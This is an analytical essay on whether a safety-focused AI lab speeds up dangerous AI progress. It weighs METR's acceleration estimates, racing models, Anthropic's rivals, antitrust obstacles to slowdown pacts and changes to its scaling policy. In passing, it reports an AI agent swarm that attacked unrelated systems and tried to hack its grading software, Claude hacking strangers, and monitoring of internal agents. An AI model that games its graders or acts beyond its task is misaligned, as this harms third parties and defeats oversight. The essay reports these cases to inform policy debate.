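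Ellen argues that customers and regulators would have forced any company to train its models in a similar way, so he discounts the benefits of RLHF. But if RLHF was inevitable, its inventors did not speed up commercial AI by much either. Ellen could reply that timing matters more for the harm than for the benefit, because developing RLHF early made the race start sooner, whereas companies could have added the safeguards whenever they had a product to sell. That is reasonable, but the harm then depends on how many months or years sooner the race started, which he does not estimate for RLHF on its own.

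80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good. Benjamin, who works there, replied to Ellen's post that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, even in roles unrelated to safety. In guidance that Ellen quoted at length, the organisation guesses that slower progress on capabilities would be better, all else equal. It also calls the distinction between safety and capabilities research "extremely fuzzy" and suggests that much work on making models more useful does not make them more dangerous. Ellen asked what that last claim was based on.

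Another commenter argued that a researcher who turns down a job at a lab achieves little, because someone less skilled and less worried about safety will take the job instead, leaving the lab's staff a little more complacent. For this reason, the commenter thought that even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking. Ellen replied that this argument treats a collective decision as an individual one. If a whole community stopped recommending these jobs and said publicly that the work was harmful, the labs would lose prestige as well as applicants.

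One person's refusal to work at a lab probably changes little, but a lab that depends on scarce specialists would be affected if many of them refused together. The commenter's argument therefore works for someone choosing a job, but it does not show that the AI safety community as a whole was right to support the labs.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

There is better evidence about how fast Anthropic is moving now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of eleven weeks' work with the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic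 gave it free use of its models.

METR's main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with clear answers), but would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. Other evidence supported the estimate, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's private indicators.

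METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers told METR there were "signs of life".

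The estimate is uncertain, since different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the tests. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it is unclear how well the finding applies to messier real-world work.

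The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they are less likely to have found one because they were looking for it.

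METR's finding leaves little doubt that Anthropic is advancing capabilities quickly. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and did not estimate how fast AI would have progressed without the company. Progress can also speed up across a whole industry. Epoch AI had earlier found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

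Google DeepMind looked for a similar effect in its own work. In October it said it had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

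These statements may not conflict, since Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. If the October finding still holds, Anthropic may be advancing the frontier in a way that at least one major rival is not, which supports the critics. If Kavukcuoglu's remark is more accurate, AI is speeding up research at several companies, and Anthropic has a stronger case that this would have happened without it. Either way, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of acceleration, because it was high at both companies but only one initially reported a speed-up.

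### A lead of four months or one week

How much a safety lab appears to speed up AI depends on what its models are compared with, as two recent releases show. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI gave it a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain would normally take a little over four months. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

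Critics can argue that a single Anthropic release moved the frontier forward by four months. A defender can reply that the world would have had an equally capable model about a week later without Anthropic, so the release brought that capability forward by only about a week.

The defender is right that GPT-6.2 Astra was not a response to Fable 5.2, because OpenAI could not have trained a frontier model from scratch in eight days. But OpenAI had known for years that Anthropic was close behind or ahead. Without such a competitor, it might have spent less on training or tested the model for longer. The short gap between the releases does not rule this out, because the pressure had been building long before either model appeared. Anthropic may also have hurried because of OpenAI.

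The four-month figure is also uncertain because it is based on the average pace since September 2024. If the frontier now moves twice as fast, five points correspond to only about two months. Comparing release dates therefore cannot settle the dispute. Evidence about how the companies made their decisions would be more useful, such as internal documents showing that OpenAI brought a release forward because it expected one from Anthropic.

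### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

The usual worry about fast AI progress is that safety research, laws and public institutions need time, and they don't automatically speed up when AI does. Anthropic's leaders largely agree, and Brinsa notes that in September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic's main defence is that it speeds up AI only a little, or that the benefits justify it.

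Acceleration caused by AI is especially worrying because it could feed on itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. Capabilities improve because developers use more computing power for training and because researchers find ways to get more out of it. If only the researchers' part speeds up, it has to more than double for overall progress to double. For instance, if each part used to contribute half, the researchers' part would have to triple. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
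2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times as many discoveries would then require four to nine times as much labour.
3. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that Anthropic's researchers must now be working about ten times as fast as they would without it.

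Staff estimates are broadly consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The Decoder reports that in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold, though Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. By the autumn, according to Cotra, staff informally estimated the gain from internal models at about twelvefold.

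Cotra argues that if better AI makes researchers even faster, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But the extrapolation might fail because, as Cotra's third step shows, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the current pace. Despite the speed-up so far, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. The fear is about later models and how little time people would have to react to them.

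Some people have argued that faster progress can reduce risk. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF and a former Anthropic trustee, warned of a *hardware overhang*. If AI research slows down while chips keep improving, someone may later combine new methods with a huge stock of hardware, and capabilities may jump suddenly. Steady progress would put the hardware to use sooner and give society more warning. In hindsight, Christiano thought this effect had been real, and he guessed that its benefit outweighed all the extra work the AI safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly over the previous five years.

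Ellen replies that AI research affects the stock of chips, because AI companies bought so many that they caused a shortage, and Nvidia responded by making more. He also points out that anyone who wants to race can make the same argument, and that Altman, who used it, later sought huge investments in new chip factories.

Ellen's reply about demand is persuasive for the period since ChatGPT, when AI companies have driven much of the growth in chip production. It is less persuasive for the years around GPT-2, when chips were improving largely for other customers. The overhang argument therefore defends what Amodei did at OpenAI better than what Anthropic is doing now. AI systems that speed up AI research also weaken the argument, because they could cause the sort of sudden jump that gradual progress was supposed to prevent.

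80,000 Hours also mentioned that moving faster might keep less cautious projects out of the field. Ellen asked whether OpenAI's speed with ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new AI projects. According to Hao, it had instead prompted Google to start them.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Anthropic replies that safety research requires frontier models. The benefits of that research might outweigh any acceleration. METR's assessment partly supports Anthropic's claim about needing frontier models, because nobody could have measured the recent speed-up properly without data on unreleased models. Some important facts about AI risk are therefore visible only inside a company at the frontier.

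But METR does not build frontier models, so it needed access to another company's. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed such access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents in a three-week exercise. Outsiders can therefore do some of this research without adding another competitor to the race. However, they need the companies' permission, and a lab that trains its own models can run experiments that outsiders cannot, such as changing how a model is trained and observing the effects.

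A lab also doesn't have to be first to study frontier models. If it were a few months behind the leader, its models would still be very similar to the most dangerous ones in existence. Anthropic answers that customers pay most for the best models. That is probably true, but it means that part of the reason to race is to pay for the research.

It is unclear how much safety research Anthropic gets in return. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Ellen thinks the amount hardly matters, because safety researchers cannot catch up while other engineers keep making models more complex. He also thinks Anthropic's founders have made no safety advance important enough to justify the speed-up they caused. His view rests on a judgement about how hard the problem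 is, and people who believe present methods can be improved step by step will not share it.

### A break-even calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how these disagreements fit together. Let *m* be the number of months by which a lab brings dangerous AI forward, and *r* the extra chance of catastrophe for each month lost. Let *p* be the chance that this lab builds the decisive system, meaning the one whose safety determines how things turn out. Finally, let *d* be how much lower the chance of catastrophe is if this lab builds it and not the rival that otherwise would. The lab reduces risk overall if

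*p* × *d* > *m* × *r*.

All the numbers in the table below are invented. Costs, benefits and results are in percentage points of risk.

| Invented case | Cost (*m* × *r*) | Benefit (*p* × *d*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much safer than its rivals, long speed-up | 6 months × 0.5 = 3 | 25% × 10 = 2.5 | 0.5 more risk |
| Much safer than its rivals, short speed-up | 1 month × 0.5 = 0.5 | 25% × 10 = 2.5 | 2 less risk |
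| Slightly safer than its rivals, short speed-up | 1 month × 0.5 = 0.5 | 25% × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 more risk |

The break-even point is *p* × *d* ÷ *r*, which comes to five months for the much safer lab and half a month for the slightly safer one. The size of the speed-up therefore can't show on its own whether a lab does more harm than good, because the answer also depends on how much safer the lab is than the company it would displace.

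The two readings of the Fable 5.2 release can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the lab does more good than harm. If *d* is 5 points and the other numbers stay the same, the benefit is 1.25 points. A one-week speed-up does about 0.1 points of harm, which is far less than the benefit, but a four-month speed-up does 2 points of harm, which is more.

People in this dispute put very different values into the formula. Anyone who accepts the overhang argument might set *r* close to zero or even negative, in which case speed does no harm. Ellen would set *d* near zero because he does not think any lab can make such systems safe, and then almost any acceleration is too much. Anthropic's case depends on a fairly large *d*, which is the hardest number to observe before someone builds the decisive system.

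The formula also leaves out safety research that other companies adopt and any influence a careful leader has on its rivals. It gives every lost month the same weight, although a month lost just before the decisive system arrives may matter far more than one lost in 2020. *m* and *p* are not independent either, because a lab that spends more on capabilities to improve its chance of building the decisive system probably also brings that system closer.

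## Whether a careful company at the front makes its rivals more careful

A careful lab at the frontier might speed up AI and still lower the overall risk if it pushed its rivals to become more careful too. Dario Amodei calls this effect the *race to the top*. The break-even formula left it out, but Anthropic's defence depends on it.

### How the race to the top would work

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three ways in which one company's caution can spread, and says it is a misreading to take the name to mean a hurry to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. First, other developers can adopt the safety techniques the company publishes. Second, responsible practices attract talented people, so companies that want to hire the same people have to match those practices. Third, detailed public analyses of the risks help outsiders oversee the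 whole industry.

His main example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

If this is how it works, rivals should mostly copy practices that outsiders can see and that barely slow them down. A candidate can praise a published safety report, and a rival can write one without delaying anything. Few candidates will hear of a decision not to train a model, and a rival that copied it would fall behind.

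Amodei says the effect is much stronger for a company at the frontier, presumably because rivals pay more attention to a company that is taking their staff and customers. But he concedes in a footnote that a company behind the frontier still has some effect, and in the main text that being ahead speeds up the whole field. So the case for leading depends on how much more influence the leader has than a company in second place, which he doesn't estimate.

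Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example makes rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards "the top". He thinks the benefit doesn't justify the harm, because he considers Anthropic's own safety standard far too low. He also doubts that hiring is a reliable signal, since candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever it is known for. *Anthropic & Dario's dream* regards Anthropic as honest, but argues that the company's main methods can only reveal problems, and that nobody will get a second try with an AI able to take over. It concludes that Anthropic does harm when it persuades policymakers and talented people that gradual testing is enough, because they would more easily see through outright denial of the risk.

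### A model in which competition lowers caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes the opposite effect. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI is safe. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

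When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader can only be as careful as its lead allows:

1. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s* and the runner-up is less skilled by an amount Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must set its own safety just below *s* − Δ.
2. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*.
3. The runner-up will therefore cut corners to win if *s* is greater than Δ ÷ *e*. To stay ahead, the leader keeps its safety at Δ ÷ *e*, or at 1 if that is lower.

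Suppose two teams have skills of 0.9 and 0.6, and *e* is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If a third team joins with a skill of 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%, even though the newcomer never wins. Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the best two. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that danger can rise when teams know more about each other's progress.

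This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that caution slows a company down and brings it no benefit. Amodei disputes this because he thinks caution attracts staff and customers. If we add these benefits to the model and they make up for half of the lost speed, the leader's safety level could double, to 0.4 in the example. They would have to make up for two thirds of the lost speed to restore the original 0.6.

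The model also assumes that teams cannot learn from one another. If the newcomer published a technique that made every AI safer without slowing any team down, it could do more good than harm.

Finally, every team in the model will cut corners if doing so is worthwhile. If the leader trusted the newcomer never to cut corners, the newcomer's arrival would change nothing. So it matters whether rivals believe Anthropic's promises, which is a reason to make those promises hard to break.

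The model partly supports Anthropic's wish to lead, because a newcomer with a skill of 1.3 would be 0.4 ahead and could choose a safety of 0.8. But this requires a large lead. A company that is roughly tied with its closest rival, as Anthropic was with OpenAI in November 2026, is in the most dangerous position in the model.

### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

Nathan Calvin is chief strategy officer at Encode AI, an advocacy group. On 19 October 2026, after Anthropic responded to criticism of its leaked draft bill, he wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei replied at length on X two days later. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out Calvin's nine criticisms and summarises Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

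| Calvin's criticism of Anthropic | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| It has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business that predates his call to slow down |
| It made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends huge amounts of computing power on speeding up AI research | The same |
| It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop from its Responsible Scaling Policy | It needed the flexibility |
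| It was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which does not bind its internal use of models | It needed the flexibility |
| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as a misconfiguration | Anthropic could have handled this better |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House announced an accord on superintelligence | The same |
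| It gave Congress a draft bill that would override parts of state law | The same |

Amodei is right about the date of at least the first item. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) appeared on 5 August, more than five weeks before he called for a slowdown. That answers only a charge of hypocrisy, because if the industry needs to slow down, what matters is how Anthropic uses its chips from now on. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company had about $800 billion in chip contracts and spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026. Most of that spending went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. This broadly supports Calvin's fourth item, although research and development includes safety work.

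The remark about second place is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's own footnote, where he writes that a company can influence its rivals without leading.

Amodei answered with nine decisions from the past year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He argued that they far outweighed Calvin's list. He pointed out that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each, and the second column below lists possible motives.

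| Anthropic's decision | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53, and other state laws | The law costs less for a company that already does most of what it requires |
| Very strict safeguards against biological misuse | It avoids blame for an attack |
| Keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June | Publicity |
| Arguing publicly for AI regulation | Influence over the rules |
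| Refusing the Department of War's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Popularity with consumers |
| Supporting controls on chip exports | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | It is harder for them to copy its models |
| Publishing long reports on its models and their risks | Reassurance for business customers |
| Contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Goodwill before the share offering |

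A *costly signal* is an action that shows a commitment is sincere because someone who was pretending would not gain from it. Each decision is therefore a costly signal only if a company that cared purely about profit would not have expected to gain from it.

The biological safeguards pass this test best. Amodei said they were so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. The company loses a measurable number of customers to prevent attacks that might never have happened. Fear of legal liability might explain some safeguards, but rivals with looser safeguards would have reason to fear it too.

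Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is also good evidence of its sincerity, even though the company benefited commercially. *I Was Wrong About Anthropic* reports that Claude reached number one on the App Store and that people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the usual rate. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on that when it risked a government blacklist. The dispute shows that Anthropic will risk losing business to keep its limits on surveillance and weapons, though it is little evidence of how carefully the company would build superintelligence.

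The Mythos delay is harder to judge. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic certainly gave up sales, but it gave up less speed, because a company can still use a model for its own research while withholding it from customers. Critics think the greatest danger lies in that research.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that AI moves far faster than political institutions, which may have annoyed officials but did not commit Anthropic to anything. Export controls and the ban on Chinese-controlled customers cost Anthropic revenue, but they also hold back its competitors, so they are ambiguous evidence of its commitment to safety.

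Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions had substantial costs and does not think any of them was a scheme. But he believes Anthropic had to make several of them for legitimate reasons unknown to the public. If so, those decisions reveal little about the company's values.

Calvin's first four items don't show whether Anthropic means what it says about safety, because any company that wants to stay at the frontier needs chips and research. The dropped commitments and the draft bill are better evidence, since in both cases Anthropic could have chosen a stricter option and still competed.

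### Whether rivals followed

Even a sincere company might not influence anyone. The clearest case of a rival copying Anthropic came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company similar to an employee's. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that within hours, Sam Altman called this "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. No law required it, and Altman credited Amodei by name. Altman's commitment was only a promise, but because he made it so quickly and credited Amodei, it is hard to explain without Anthropic's example.

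Published safety frameworks are the most frequently cited example, but a weaker one. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar documents within eight months. *Two Anthropics* points out that such similarities do not prove Anthropic's influence, because all the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. The dates partly support this. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the following one, in February 2025. Meta released its framework that month, and xAI a draft.

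Meta and xAI therefore seem to have acted because of the deadline. OpenAI's case is less clear, because it acted before there was a deadline but when governments were already paying attention. Anthropic may also have influenced the governments, whose request in Seoul resembled its policy. California has since passed a law, which Anthropic supported, requiring large developers to publish frameworks. If that support helped the law pass, Anthropic did make its rivals more careful, but through politics rather than the market forces Amodei describes. A company doesn't need the best model to lobby for a law, although being a leader may help it get lawmakers to listen.

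In other cases, rivals clearly did not follow. By Amodei's own account, competitors responded to Anthropic's biological safeguards by advertising that theirs were less restrictive, as one would expect in a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic still does. In July 2026, Google and OpenAI signed an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic also had a commercial reason to refuse, since free models compete with the paid access that all three companies sell.

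These cases are few, but they fit the idea that rivals copy visible measures that do little harm to their business. A company can admit evaluators or publish a framework without delaying a model, but it loses customers at once if it blocks biology questions. The race to the top may therefore spread many useful habits without spreading the restraint that hurts business, which Anthropic's critics care most about. Imitation could also make rivals less careful if they copied Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitments.

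### The argument that only profit-maximisers can lead

Some critics think a safety lab's intentions hardly matter, because competition will force it to behave like any other company. Building frontier models takes more money than donors can provide. Investors and suppliers of computing power can provide it, but they want a return and can move their money to a rival. A lab that keeps turning down profitable opportunities will therefore lose its funding, then its best researchers, and finally its place at the frontier. These critics conclude that any lab still at the frontier must be maximising profit.

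OpenAI is the usual example. Its nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, and within days he was back in charge. Competing has become far more expensive since then. In *Dylan Patel*, an interview with the chip analyst of that name, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. If he is right, a company that earned less from its chips would soon struggle to buy any.

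But this argument shows only that a frontier company must make a great deal of money, not that it must take every profitable opportunity. Safety also helps sell models, up to a point, because businesses want reliable ones. Anthropic kept its strict biological safeguards and delayed Mythos, and it still led the field in November.

However, Anthropic made these sacrifices while it was growing extremely fast. *I Was Wrong About Anthropic* puts its revenue at $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 and $30 billion by April 2026. A company growing that quickly can afford to lose some customers. The critics' argument will be tested if Anthropic falls behind or its revenue stops growing, and it now has public shareholders who would notice. If Anthropic keeps its costly precautions then, the argument is wrong, or at least much too strong.

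### Amodei's call to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Imitation seems less likely to produce this kind of restraint than any other. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

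He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that current models are worth studying, and that another year or two of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

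Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Grech reports that Donald Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and called its premise a "sick conspiracy". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

A slowdown could benefit the company in front, but in the racing model a secure lead also allows that company to be careful. So the plan shouldn't be rejected just because it could benefit Anthropic, though that benefit is a good reason for someone else to set the limits.

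In his November follow-up, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. Unlike the Mythos delay, a training delay can slow a company's own research, so it is closer to what the critics want. How much it slowed Anthropic depends on how long it lasted and what the company did in the meantime.

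### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter even plainly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the antitrust problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

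Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the case rests almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and their decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They want triple damages and an order to stop, but they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

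Public support for the same idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed pact, and the companies can argue they were discussing safety, not limits on output. Still, a cautious lawyer would now advise an executive to say less about slowing down. The race to the top carries less legal risk, because a company that copies a rival's safety practice on its own has not agreed to anything.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and think that companies can hold safety talks without one. That may be true of sharing test results, but it is less convincing for an agreement on speed, the part of Amodei's plan that most needs every major company to join. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid the problem, since the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

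### Soares's argument about duty

Anthropic calls its decision to build frontier AI a "calculated bet" in a passage that Lawfare quotes. Nate Soares argued in November 2026 that even if the bet is right, the people who make it have a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances behind it.

A factory owner who says he pollutes a river because a cleaner factory would go bankrupt is in a similar position. If he means it, he should be the first to support a pollution limit for every factory, and people will doubt him if he doesn't. The argument is powerful because it doesn't depend on how much Anthropic speeds up AI. Even if the company lowers the overall risk, it still has to try to end the race.

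Amodei's two essays are the best reply to Soares's charge that Anthropic's leaders have fallen short of this duty. Shortly before the share offering, he asked for legal limits that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. But he also wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, so he wants to change the circumstances less than Soares does. The draft bill Anthropic had shown to Congress did not include his ideas on pacing. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, that they were too new. That was a fair explanation in October, and the principles Amodei published in November partly fill the gap.

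Soares's complaint about candour is harder to answer. Neither antitrust law nor competition prevents Amodei from telling a television interviewer plainly whether he thinks AI could kill everyone. A defender could say that alarming language would reduce his influence with a president who already calls such fears a conspiracy. But voters and politicians are unlikely to support a costly slowdown if the people who understand the danger best play it down.

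Soares's version of the duty may be too demanding, since nobody does everything possible about any problem. A more modest duty would be to avoid making the race harder to stop. By that standard, the most serious items on Calvin's list are the draft bill, which could have made it harder for governments to block a dangerous model, and the remark about second place, which signaled to every rival that it needed to be first.

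## Whether the companies keep their safety promises

In the racing model, a careful newcomer does no harm if the leader can trust it never to cut corners on safety, so it matters whether a safety lab keeps its promises. Anthropic's most detailed promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 and has changed eight times since.

### How the policy works

The original policy was a set of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it replaced them. If a model passed a *capability threshold*, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against users misusing the model and thieves copying its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an *AI Safety Level*, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely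 undefined, because it didn't yet know what much more capable models would need.

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version and list what changed, but no regulator or other outside body has to agree to the changes. About once a year, an outside reviewer is supposed to check whether the company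 followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

### The changes before 2026

On its web page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the policy in the first year. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that none of this had made its models significantly more dangerous.

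These were small lapses, and Anthropic reported them itself. But it also relaxed some of the rules it had failed to follow. Version 2.0, in October 2024, allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three, and no longer required the tests to leave a sixfold margin before the next threshold. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably.

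Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in March 2025, dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. Anthropic acknowledged this in the policy's changelog, but the notice on its website mentions only the replacement, a promise to reconsider the thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards. Someone who read only the notice would have thought Anthropic had simply added a commitment.

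Version 2.2 followed in May 2025, the same month that Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, the only insiders that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it.

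The ASL-3 rules against misuse were more successful. To comply with them, Anthropic developed increasingly accurate *classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy inside the company, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a similar policy. He says the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and they all knew from the policy what the company was trying to achieve.

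### Version 3 and the end of the promise to pause

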